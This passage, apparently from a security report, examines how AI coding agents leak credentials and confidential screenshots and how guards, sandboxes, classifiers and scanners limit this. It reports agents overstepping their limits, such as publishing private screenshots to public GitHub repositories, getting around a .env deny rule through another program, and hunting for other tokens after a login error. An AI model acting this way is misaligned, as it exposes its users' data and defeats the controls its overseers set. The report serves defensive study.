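New secrets on public GitHub rose by 34% in 2025, but public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The record number of leaked secrets is therefore not by itself evidence that the average commit has become more dangerous, although the total matters more to someone trying to clean up the leaks. The fall is compatible with a higher rate for Claude Code, since its commits may be a small share of the total and other commits may have improved.

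### Better designs for files that tools write

The most useful change is to keep the credential out of the saved rule, so that sharing the file doesn't expose the credential. Apiiro advises developers to approve patterns instead of exact commands. Anthropic's documentation includes examples such as `Bash(npm run test *)`, which lets the agent run any of a project's tests.

Patterns carry a risk of their own because they permit more than the command that the developer looked at. A pattern for running tests is fairly safe, but `Bash(psql *)` would let the agent delete a table as easily as add a column. For a command like this, it is better to keep the exact rule and take the password out of the command:

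| Command the agent proposes | What an exact rule would save |
|---|---|
| `PGPASSWORD=dummy-pass-123 psql -f add_column.sql` | The password |
| `PGPASSWORD="$DB_PASSWORD" psql -f add_column.sql` | Only the name `DB_PASSWORD` |

Both commands use an environment variable, so advice to "use environment variables" can be misleading. The ironPeak post describes secrets passed as environment variables, but their values were written in the commands, so Claude Code saved them. The safer command refers to a value stored elsewhere. The shell looks up that value only when the command runs, so the text Claude Code saves never contains it. A rule saved this way also keeps working after someone rotates the password.

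Before saving a rule, the tool itself could check the command for likely credentials. If it found any, it could offer the developer a one-time approval or ask the agent to rewrite the command with a variable. This check would miss some passwords, especially short ones that look like ordinary words. If it wrongly flagged a harmless command, the developer would have to approve that command again next time, which is a minor annoyance.

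Storing approvals outside the project would protect passwords that such a check misses. An approval records one person's decision about one machine, so there is little reason to keep it with the source code. Claude Code already stores some approvals this way, since `~/.claude.json` lists the allowed tools for each project. If the exact commands were stored there too, people would not include them when they commit the project, publish a package or zip the folder. Teams that want common rules could still put them in the shared settings file, where colleagues can review them.

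Credentials in the home folder can still leak, though. Some developers publish their personal settings so that they can reuse them on other machines. Malware can also read a plain text file in one folder as easily as in another. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm and searched its victims' files for secrets. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of configuration files, so a password deleted from the current file may remain in a backup. Moving the approvals to the home folder prevents accidental sharing but does little against someone who already has access to the machine.

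If a tool must keep private files in a project, the rule that excludes them from Git should be in the project too. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding `.claude/settings.local.json` to each repository's `.gitignore`, and argues that Claude Code should have done this itself. GitLab customers on paid plans can put the line in a template so that new projects start with it, and can set the server to reject the file by name.

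A tool might avoid editing `.gitignore` partly because the whole team shares that file, and an unrequested change would appear in the next commit. Claude Code could instead put a small `.gitignore` inside the `.claude` folder, listing only the private settings file. Git also reads exclusion lists in subfolders, so the list would move with the folder and take effect as soon as someone turned the project into a repository. The list would not keep the settings file out of every archive or Docker image, so it protects less than keeping the password out of the file or the file out of the project.

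An exclusion in `.gitignore` also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks, so a developer who adds one may go on publishing new passwords until they remove the file from tracking. Apiiro, like GitHub, advises rotating every credential the file has ever contained before starting the clean-up. The developer can then remove the file from Git's tracking, add the exclusion, and delete every saved rule that contains a secret.

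## When a tool offers no private way to share

In the settings-file case, someone had to commit a file before outsiders could read it. An agent can also put its handoff in a public place on its own initiative because its tool has no private one. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes how this happened with screenshots. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages belonging to developers at over 300 organisations. Its examples are mostly confidential screens, not credentials, but a password on one of those screens would have become public in the same way.

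### From a request for screenshots to a public repository

When a developer changes how a page looks, reviewers usually want to see pictures of it before and after. A person can drag these into the pull request in a browser. According to GitHub's *Attaching files*, only people with access to a private repository can view files attached in it. Coding agents mostly work from the command line, where they use GitHub's `gh` program. Until September 2026, `gh` could add only text to a pull request.

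Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), a Japanese account of the findings, gives the usual sequence:

1. A developer asks an agent for a visual fix, with before-and-after pictures for the reviewer.
2. The agent makes the fix and takes the screenshots, but `gh` has no way to attach them.
3. The agent tries a private repository in the developer's personal GitHub account. Either the upload fails, or it works and the reviewer can't open the pictures.
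4. The agent creates a public repository in the same account and uploads the pictures there.

If this account is right, many of the agents tried something private first and would probably have used a private attachment if `gh` had offered one.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026. The agent had to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result. It created a second, public repository for its two screenshots. It wrote that GitHub can't display images from a private repository in a pull request because the server that fetches them "fetches anonymously". It also wrote that reviewers had to see the images and that the project had to contain nothing except its one web page. A public repository met both requirements. The agent had noted that the project was private, but it treated this as an obstacle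 to displaying the images, not as a reason to keep them private.

Glow describes a single session, which shows that a recent agent can behave this way but not how often it does. Glow also calls the agent's reasoning representative of many affected organisations, which is harder to establish because a public screenshot shows what an agent did but not why.

The agent was also wrong that a public repository was the only option. By June 2026, the `gh` extension *gh attach* could keep images inside the private repository, where logged-in reviewers could see them. The skill *gh-upload*, listed on skills.sh in August, sends the picture to the same address that GitHub's website uses, so people without access to the repository get an error. But neither was part of `gh`, and an agent that had neither installed could easily miss both.

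Another extension with the same name keeps screenshots private but can create a different risk. It uploads them using the cookie that keeps a developer logged in to GitHub's website. On a machine without a browser, the developer has to put that cookie in an environment variable, and the instructions in skills.sh's *gh attach* warn that it is "a full account credential". Every program the agent starts may then inherit the cookie, and anyone who obtains it can use the developer's whole account.

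Agents looked for somewhere else to put the pictures because the function was missing, but that does not explain why they chose somewhere public. An agent could have left the files on the developer's machine and asked her to drag them into the pull request, so better judgement would also have prevented the exposure. But the maker of `gh` could solve the problem for every agent that uses it by adding the function, without relying on each agent to make the right choice.

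### What the images showed

| What Glow counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal images | Over 13,000 |
| Repositories that held them | Over 900 |
| Organisations affected | Over 300 |
| Cases with images in a repository under an employee's own username | 93% |
| Organisations where developers used gitshot, a screenshot tool | About a third |

TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of organisations at 343. They include a Fortune 500 travel company and a developer of frontier AI models, though Glow doesn't name any of them.

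At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent published screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the published images showed an internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two screen recordings showed, step by step, the system for moving money.

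The manufacturer's security team had not noticed the images, which were still online when Glow got in touch. The agent had worked on the employee's laptop through the employee's personal GitHub account, so a check of the company's own repositories would have found nothing. Glow therefore advises companies to check the public account of everyone who commits to their private repositories, including people who have since left. The check should also cover gists, which are GitHub's pages for sharing snippets, and releases, which are downloadable versions of a project. Images attached to a release don't appear in the repository's list of files, so the repository can look empty.

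These figures come from one company, Glow, which sells products for controlling AI tools on employees' machines. Mynavi News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, so outsiders can't check the totals or estimate how many cases it missed. Glow also hasn't established whether anyone else downloaded the images. Without a count of the screenshots that agents shared safely, the study can't show how likely an agent is to make a screenshot public.

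It is also unclear how many of the exposures resulted from an agent's decision. Developers at about a third of the organisations were using gitshot, and Glow reports that agents found the tool themselves at "several" large ones. Elsewhere, a developer may have installed it and told the agent to use it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* attributes the leak to agents in its headline, which is fair for the cases Glow describes in detail but may not be for all 13,000 images.

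Credential exposure is the least certain part of Glow's findings. Glow's summary for search engines mentions exposed secrets and live administrator access, but its article gives no count of credentials, and its detailed examples are of customer data and unreleased features. Glow advises affected companies to rotate any credentials legible in the images.

That advice is sound even without a count, because anyone who receives a screenshot can read whatever is legible in it. A screenshot may show an API key on a settings page or a token in a browser's address bar. If the agent in the migration example attached a screenshot of its terminal to prove that the migration had worked, the failed login and its connection string might still be visible above the success message. A recording is riskier because a viewer can pause it on a password that was on the screen for half a second. Most secret scanners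 wouldn't detect any of this, because they scan text and not images.

### How one workaround became a habit

gitshot is a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. It puts them under a tag called `_gitshot`, where anyone who knows the name can download them. Glow found over 100 public accounts that had exposed internal work this way, including those of four employees at one payments company.

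A tool like this removes the moment when an agent might have reconsidered. The agent in the Minesweeper test had to create a public repository, and it used the word "public" in its explanation. With gitshot, an agent can run one command that appears to fulfill the developer's request to show a reviewer a screenshot.

Skills can have the same effect across a whole company. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers started publishing review screenshots in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. This company accounts for roughly one in 13 of the images Glow found.

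The first agent had at least run into a problem and looked for a solution. The others got the solution as an instruction, with no sign that it had been a compromise. An engineer who read the skill might have objected, but each pull request on its own looked normal and had the working pictures the reviewer had asked for.

People also publish skills of this kind for others to install. The skill hub for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, includes *github-image-hosting*, which uploads images for GitHub to a public host run by another company. According to the hub's security audit, the skill is clearly documented, and its main risk is the accidental upload of sensitive screenshots. The audit also notes that the skill's documentation describes small uploads as permanent, so a user who noticed a password in one might be unable to delete the picture, leaving rotation of the password as the only remedy.

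### What GitHub changed

On 1 September 2026, four weeks before Glow published its findings, GitHub released version 2.99.0 of `gh` with an option called `--attach`. An agent can now create a pull request and add its pictures in one command:

```
gh pr create --title "Fix billing header" --body-file notes.md --attach before.png --attach after.png
```

The option also works when someone edits or comments on a pull request or an issue, which is GitHub's name for a bug report or request. It accepts common image and video formats. GitHub says in the announcement that coding agents can now "show a result rather than describe it".

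A person or agent needs write access to the repository to attach a picture, and the repository's settings control who can see the picture. In a private repository, pictures are visible to the people who can already read the pull request, so neither the developer nor the agent has to choose an audience.

GitHub's *More secure private attachments* (2023) explains that anyone with the address of an attached picture could once open it without logging in, even if it came from a private repository. GitHub changed this in May 2023 for new attachments only and left the older ones protected by long, hard-to-guess addresses. Such an address is in effect a bearer credential. If `gh` had gained attachments before 2023, agents would have had an official way to share pictures that was only partly private.

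The new option leaves several gaps:

- It doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations run on their own machines. Many of them chose it to keep their code in-house, and their agents still have no official way to attach a picture from the command line.
- In a public repository, anyone can open the attachments without logging in. An agent that works on an open project can still publish a terminal screenshot with a password in it.
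- At launch, it accepted only the token from an ordinary `gh` login or a classic personal access token. This left out GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to particular repositories, so a company that had given its agent a narrower credential might have found the private route closed.
- Agents with an older version of `gh` don't have it.

GitHub has since worked on the third gap. According to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of GitHub's own notes, version 2.102.0 added another type of token for some users. Version 2.103.2, from 23 October, stopped `gh` from rejecting tokens itself and left that decision to GitHub's server, including for tokens that automated programs use.

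Saved skills are harder to correct. The gh-upload skill's instructions begin with the statement that `gh` "cannot attach files", which was true in August and became false within days. That skill does little harm because its own method is private. But the software vendor's agents had a skill for publishing pictures on every ticket, and an agent that follows it never tries to attach a picture privately, so it doesn't find out that it now can. GitHub added `--attach` to its own skill for `gh`, but it can't correct the copies and home-made versions on other people's machines. A company that has used such a workaround should update `gh` and delete the workaround from its skills, memory files and instruction files.

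There seems to be no public measurement yet of whether agents now create fewer public repositories for screenshots. GitHub has recorded how many attachments people make with `gh` since version 2.100.0, so it could report how quickly they adopted the option. That figure alone wouldn't settle the question, since agents could attach more pictures privately while still publishing others because of old skills. Repeating Glow's search on images uploaded after 1 September would be more informative, but only Glow knows its method. A laboratory could also run the Minesweeper task many times with the old and new versions of `gh`, adding a skill that describes the public workaround in some runs.

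### Designing a function for sharing

To avoid the same problem, the makers of other tools should check that an agent can privately attach the evidence reviewers normally ask for, using the credential it already has, before they let it create pull requests, tickets or reports. For years, GitHub offered a private way to attach pictures only in the browser. People hardly noticed the limitation because they could switch to the browser, but an agent at the command line had to find another way.

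An attachment should also have the same audience as the thing it is attached to. If each picture had its own setting, the agent could choose the wrong one, and somebody would have to correct every picture if the audience changed. Inheriting the audience keeps a picture from becoming available to everyone on the internet, though reviewers could still see a credential in it that they aren't entitled to.

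Publishing should be a separate step that a person has to confirm. A "public" option on a command isn't enough, because the agent can set it without asking. In the Minesweeper test, the agent chose to make the repository public and explained why. Developers tire of approving routine commands, but few tasks involve making something public, so these requests would be rare enough for people to read. Help Net Security reports Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should decide whether agents can work unattended. A company can go further and use a guard on tool calls to block agents from creating public repositories.

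Some companies prefer to make sharing easy and let users restrict it afterwards. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, a security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with AI coding tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. One of the platforms replied that users can change their privacy settings with one click, and that a public app is no more a breach than a public web page. That defence is reasonable for users who meant to publish, but the setting doesn't help those who don't know their app is public, and an agent that builds an app for someone may never mention it.

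Finally, when a private route fails, the error message should name a safe alternative. An agent reads the message and acts on it straight away, so a bare refusal leaves it to invent the next step. The table gives some examples of what a tool could print:

| Situation | Message that invites a workaround | Message with a safe next step |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't support attachments | `Upload failed` | `This server does not accept attachments from gh. Ask the user to add after.png in the browser.` |
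| The agent's token can't attach files | `403 Forbidden` | `This token cannot attach files. Keep after.png and tell the user.` |
| The agent tries to create a public repository | `Repository created` | `Anyone could read this repository. To show images to reviewers, use gh pr edit --attach.` |

The second message doesn't suggest a more powerful token, because an agent might then go looking for one. Since version 2.100.0, GitHub's `gh` has printed the full help for a command when a coding agent uses it incorrectly, so an agent that guesses the wrong option for attaching a picture can find the right one.

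An old version of a tool can't print advice about a feature that came later, so the agent's instructions have to cover that case. skills.sh's *github-image-upload* (2026), a skill with about 1,200 installs, does this well. It permits an agent to publish only when the task authorises it, and tells the agent to paste text evidence as text, not as a picture. If the installed `gh` has no `--attach`, the agent finishes preparing the screenshots and reports which version it needs. It must not upgrade `gh` on its own, because a request to upload a picture isn't permission to change the developer's software. The reviewer waits longer for the pictures, but they stay on the developer's machine until she updates `gh` or adds them in the browser herself.

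## Guards that check an agent's actions

The image-upload skill keeps a screenshot private only if the agent follows the skill's instructions. A tool-level guard allows, blocks or alters a tool call before it runs, whatever the agent has decided. Coding agents come with several such guards, and a company can add other limits on the developer's machine or at the service that receives the work. The table lists the main guards and limits from weakest to strongest, as Claude Code and GitLab implement them, starting with written instructions, which aren't really guards but are often used instead of them. "Managed settings" are installed by a company's administrator and can't be overridden by a developer.

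| Guard | What it goes by | What it can do | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model's reading of it | Make an action less likely | Anyone who can edit it, and the agent may ignore it anyway |
| Permission prompt | A person's reading of the command | Allow once, allow from now on, or refuse | The user, unless managed settings prevent it |
| Deny rule | The tool's name and the file path or command text | Block the call | Whoever can edit the settings file; for a managed rule, only the administrator |
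| Hook | The whole tool call, plus anything its author makes it look up | Block the call, force a prompt, or skip the prompt | Whoever can edit the settings file that contains it |
| Action classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Block the call and tell the agent why | The user, by choosing another mode |
| Sandbox | The files and hosts that a running program tries to reach | Refuse access | The user, unless managed settings require it |
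| Receiving service | What arrives, such as the names of files in a push | Reject it | The administrators of the service or project |

### Instructions and permission prompts

Some agents in Roleke's test opened configuration files despite an instruction not to. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) describe agents that disobeyed an instruction, apologised, and disobeyed it again shortly afterwards in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. The three developed Terok, an environment for running coding agents in containers, and they base their account on personal experience and other people's reports rather than a count of incidents. An instruction is still worth writing because it can point the agent to a better method, such as a script that runs the migration without printing the password.

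A `.claudeignore` file looks like a guard but has no effect, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Developers have to write its entries as deny rules instead. In July 2025, a developer asked for such a file to keep secrets away from Claude Code. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) cites that request and calls for stronger protection.

A permission prompt lets a person refuse a command before it runs. But Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands, including `cat` and `grep`, without a prompt, so the agent can print the project's `.env` file without approval unless the developer has added a rule. The prompt also shows only the command, not its output, so even a careful reader could not tell from a prompt for `./migrate.sh` that a failed login prints the connection string.

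Many people don't read permission prompts carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate for prompts at 93%. These high rates don't prove that people approve without reading, since most commands are harmless.

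An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a fall, but paid testers had less to lose than people who care about the project, and may tire faster. Anthropic also published the result in support of a feature that replaces the prompts. There seems to be no direct count of how often people approve a prompt without reading it.

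A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can also save a password in the settings file.

### A rule against reading `.env`

A deny rule applies to the hundredth call exactly as it did to the first. A developer who wants to keep the agent out of `.env` can add this to Claude Code's settings:

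```json
{ "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(./.env)"] } }
```

Suppose the migration then fails because a setting is missing, and the agent looks for the cause:

1. The agent tries to open `.env` with its file tool. Claude Code compares the path with the rule and refuses.
2. The agent proposes `cat .env`. Claude Code recognises `cat` as a command that reads files, and refuses again.
3. The agent runs the project's own settings check, a program that loads `.env` and prints what it finds. The command doesn't mention `.env`, so the rule doesn't match.
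4. The program prints the database password, and Claude Code adds it to the context.

The agent may not have intended to get around the rule. A settings check is a normal way to find a missing setting, and the developer might have run it herself. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a deny rule covers the file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a program that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont also warns that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

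Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. Blocking every Python program might close this gap, but it could also stop the migration. Lists of forbidden commands are never complete, and Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents find ways around them even when the agents are only trying to finish the task.

A deny rule takes precedence over any rule that allows the same call, and a developer can't undo a deny rule set in managed settings. But on a personal machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, an add-on that the developer installs can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

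A hook is a command that Claude Code runs before each tool call, and it can check more than a rule can. Before a commit, for example, a hook could list the files to be committed and block the commit if one of them was `.claude/settings.local.json`. A hook can't override a deny rule, so a faulty hook won't allow access to a file that a rule blocks. But a hook has to decide before the program runs, so it usually can't check what the program will print.

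### A model that judges each action

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a second model that decides whether an action can go ahead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the tool output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about whether to block it.

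Unlike a deny rule, the classifier can take into account what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode now aims to block such searches. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, much like the agents in *PixelLeak*, but auto mode stopped it. The classifier's input now also includes whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted destination.

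The classifier can still miss a credential. It doesn't see tool output, so it can't detect that a program has just printed a password. It also doesn't review edits to files inside the project, so the agent can write the password into a handoff note unchecked. The classifier may review the command that publishes the note, but that command may contain only the file's name.

Anthropic has published several measurements:

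| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees | The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted | It missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | It missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | It missed 11%, and the testers missed 86% |

The 52 real actions most resemble accidents, but the sample is small. The classifier missed nine of them (17%), which is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic therefore advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

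False alarms at a rate of 0.4% per call also accumulate over a session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because a session with 26 checked calls has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

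None of these figures measures accidental credential exposure. The tests also cover deleted branches, changes to production systems and deliberate theft. There seems to be no public figure for how often the classifier, or any other guard in the first table, stops an agent from accidentally handing over a password.

### Limits on files and network destinations

A sandbox restricts the files and network hosts that a program can reach. In Claude Code, it is off by default and, when turned on, applies to shell commands and every program they start. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the sandbox from permissions, which decide when the agent asks for approval.

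Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox. With the sandbox on, the rule against `.env` should therefore stop the settings check too, because the operating system blocks every program in the sandbox from opening the file. But the migration also fails if it gets its password from `.env`. A sandbox can't let a program use a password and also guarantee that the program won't print it. Blocking the file is a good choice for tasks that don't need the password, such as changing the colour of a page header.

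The default settings leave much of this protection unused. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including the usual folders for cloud logins and remote-login keys, until someone blocks those folders. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox and can disable these retries, but developers can still add to the list of programs that run outside it.

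Network limits are stricter by default, because a command needs approval for each new host, but the sandbox checks only the host's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. This gives little protection to handoffs, which usually go to a host the agent needs for its work. An agent that can reach GitHub to open a pull request can also put a password in the description or, if its login permits, create a public repository. A list of approved hosts would probably not have prevented the uploads in *PixelLeak*, since they went to GitHub.

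### A check at the receiving end

A service that receives an agent's work can reject it. GitLab recommends a push rule against `.claude/settings.local.json`, the file in which Claude Code saves approved commands. An administrator enters a pattern for the file's name, and GitLab rejects any push that would add a matching file, in any folder and on any branch. The developer sees an error message containing the pattern. The rule works even if the agent's own guards are off or the developer's laptop has no exclusion list.

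The rule has two limits. It checks only files that a push adds, so if the settings file is already in the repository, GitLab accepts later changes to it, including newly saved passwords. A team has to remove existing copies first. And when an administrator sets the rule for a group of projects, GitLab copies it only into projects created afterwards. For existing projects, the administrator has to set the rule in each one, by hand or with a short script.

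A filename rule also can't stop a password in a file with an ordinary name, such as a handoff note. To catch it, GitLab has to check the contents of the push, which is a form of output scanning. Neither check applies if the agent sends its work to a different service.

### One route guarded, another left open

The gap in the `.env` rule is an example of a wider problem. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, the agent had several routes to similar powers, such as a file tool and a shell, and a control on one might not cover another. Of those 152 projects, 142 had approval or authorisation controls, but projects often didn't apply them consistently across equivalent routes.

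In 155 projects, the configuration could pass credentials to tools or other programs. Of these, 56 (36.1%) had no visible method for managing secrets or removing them from output. Most agents need at least a key for their model provider, so the total of 155 is less alarming than it looks. The 56 projects without visible secret handling are more worrying, although some may rely on hosted services that the researchers couldn't inspect. The researchers also didn't test whether the controls in the other 99 projects worked.

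Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by what it protects, not by the interface the agent uses. For the `.env` file, the control would have to keep the password out of the context whether the agent uses the file tool, the shell or an outside service. They also recommend that each sensitive route have a test that fails if somebody removes the guard. Such a test could put a canary credential in `.env`, run the settings check and look for the credential in the agent's context. This would reveal the gap that the deny rule leaves.

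### A layered setup at Apache

Apache's *Secure agent setup* describes how to combine several guards. It is for software projects that use Claude Code to process reports of vulnerabilities before anyone has made them public. The setup has these parts:

- A wrapper starts Claude Code with a clean environment, so that it doesn't inherit the developer's keys as environment variables.
- A sandbox hides the developer's home folder from shell commands, apart from listed exceptions, and limits network access to 14 hosts.
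- Deny rules keep the agent's file tools out of cloud logins, remote-login keys and `.env` files.
- Claude Code asks the user before the agent pushes code, opens a pull request or comments on an issue.
- A hook displays a red warning when the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox.

The prompts appear when work leaves the machine. This uses a person's attention better than having them approve every command, and the reviewer has something specific to look for.

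Apache treats the login for GitHub's `gh` program differently from most other credentials. The program needs its token to work, so the sandbox lets shell commands read the folder that contains it, but a deny rule stops the agent's file tool from opening that folder. This prevents the agent from reading the token while looking for something else. It doesn't guarantee Apache's stated aim that the agent should never see the token, because any program in the sandbox can read the folder and might print its contents.

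The setup also protects its own settings. The sandbox stops shell commands from changing the files that define it, and deny rules stop the file tools from editing them. Apache accepts some gaps, including one kind of request to GitHub that can change data without a prompt, because the project's own skills don't make changes that way.

Such a setup takes work to maintain. A fault in how Claude Code handled one setting meant that a session could write to the project folder but not read from it. Apache had to supply a script that adds the folder's full path to the settings on each machine. A developer who ran into the fault without the script might well have switched the sandbox off.

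### When the agent is only trying to help

A helpful agent that can't open a file or log in will usually look for another way. Guards that match text are weak against this because a different command can have the same effect. A permission prompt depends on how carefully someone reads it, and people read less carefully as prompts accumulate. The classifier works better here than a rule because it evaluates a command's effect, but it can wrongly treat a vague request as permission.

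Claude Code applies its permission rules before a program starts, so it has to predict what a command will do, mainly from the text of the call. A sandbox doesn't have to predict this, because the operating system checks each attempt to open a file while the program runs. Nor does a receiving service such as GitLab, which checks the push on a server that the agent doesn't control. Vyskočil and colleagues follow the same principle in Terok, treating the agent as untrusted and putting the safeguards outside its container. The agent can't weaken these outside limits by rewording its command or choosing another, but they still depend on correct settings and on the software that enforces them.

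A firm limit helps only if it covers the exposure in question. In the migration example, none of these guards would reliably keep the connection string out of the agent's context. The developer wanted the migration to run, the program was authorized to use the password, and the agent needed the error message to correct its mistake.

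## Scanning output for credentials

A connection string that has reached the agent's context can still be removed from whatever the agent passes on. Output scanning means searching text for credentials before anyone stores, sends or publishes it. The scanner reads what a command has already printed, so it doesn't have to predict the output, but it does have to distinguish passwords from other text.

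### How a scanner recognises a credential

Many providers give their credentials a fixed format. An AWS access key starts with `AKIA`, and a key for the email service SendGrid consists of `SG.` followed by blocks of 22 and 43 characters. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two widely used open-source scanners, have long lists of such formats and flag text that matches one. Matching is fast and identifies the service that issued the key, which helps whoever has to rotate it.

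Whether a pattern matches can also depend on the text around the key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) put generated credentials in twelve contexts, such as a quoted setting, a list and a web address. Gitleaks 8.21.2 found an AWS key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed it in `f(AKIA...)`, because its rule allowed only certain characters after the key and a closing bracket wasn't one of them. Commas and `&`, which often follows a key in a web address, caused the same fault. It affected six of the nine credential types that gitleaks could detect. Gitleaks' own tests missed the fault because they always put the credential in the same position. Later versions may differ.

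Punctuation caused no problems for TruffleHog, but the tool reported an AWS access key ID only when the matching secret key was in the same file. This avoids pointless alerts, since the ID gives no access by itself, but an agent that wrote the ID and the secret key to separate files could expose both without an alert.

A key with no known format may still stand out because it looks random. Scanners measure this with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string contains many different characters in similar proportions:

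$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string that consists of character $i$, and the result is in bits per character. In `password`, the letter "s" makes up two of the eight characters and six other letters appear once each:

$$H = \tfrac{2}{8}\log_2 4 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75$$

Eight different characters would score 3, the maximum for that length, so entropy hardly distinguishes a common word from a short random string. In the migration command, the password `dummy-pass-123` scores 3.38, while the harmless file name `add_column.sql`, which is just as long, scores 3.52. A threshold low enough to catch the password would flag the file name too. Entropy works better on long strings, and the entropy check in Mishra's own scanner considers only quoted strings of at least 20 characters. But checksums and commit identifiers are also long and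 look random.

Keyword rules search for a label, such as `password` or `token`, near a value. They can find a short password with no distinctive format if its label is one the rule's author expected. They also flag example passwords in manuals.

A language model can use the surrounding text to tell an example from a real credential. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used 761 patterns to find possible secrets, then gave a model each candidate with a 200-character window of surrounding code. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had several cooperating models check the string, the text around it and how the rest of the project uses the file. Checking how the project uses the file could help with a private key stored in its own file, where there is no surrounding text to read.

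Some scanners also test a credential by using it to make a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the credential, the alert is almost certainly real. According to its *Credential Scanning* page, the software project QDash uses gitleaks to check for patterns before each commit. TruffleHog later scans the project's history and reports only secrets that it has verified.

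A live check has drawbacks, though. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials in live web applications, warns that each check leaves an entry in the provider's logs and can set off a security alert. A failed check is also weak evidence that a credential is harmless. If the database in the migration example accepts connections only from the company's network, a scanner outside it can't log in even with the right password.

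If the system already holds the credential, for example because the host loaded it from `.env`, it can search for that exact string and avoid this guesswork.

### Where a scan can run

| Where | What the scanner reads | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | A program's output, before the host adds it to the context | The password entering the context, the transcript and later handoffs |
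| Message or note | The text, just before the agent posts it | Exposure to the readers, though the password stays in the transcript |
| Commit | The files that the agent is about to commit | The password entering the repository's history |
| Push | Commits on their way to the server | Exposure to everyone else who can read the repository |
| After publication | Public or shared files, packages and websites | Only further exposure, if somebody rotates the password quickly |

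Exact matching and patterns are fast enough to run on every tool call, and a small model can be too. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks bug reports while people write them, with each check taking about a fifth of a second. The tool also works with the command-line programs for GitHub and GitLab, where an agent would need it. Live checks depend on an outside service, so they suit a scan that nobody is waiting for.

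Checking tool output would protect the most, but iTnews quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Claude Code has not removed secrets in the past and that "there are many good tools for that". One such tool, from the code-checking company Sonar, installs a hook that scans for secrets before an agent reads or writes a file, though such a hook can't check what a program will print.

Scans also differ in whether they read the commits themselves or only the current files. If an agent commits a password and then deletes it in a second commit, a scan of the current files finds nothing, but anyone who receives the repository can still read the password in the first commit. Sonar's usual check before a push reads the commits and identifies the one that introduced the secret, but one of its alternative installations scans only the current copies of the changed files.

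### Passwords that look like ordinary words

Apiiro ran gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 public Claude Code settings files in which it had found a secret. iTnews reports the results, from which the number found by at least one scanner follows:

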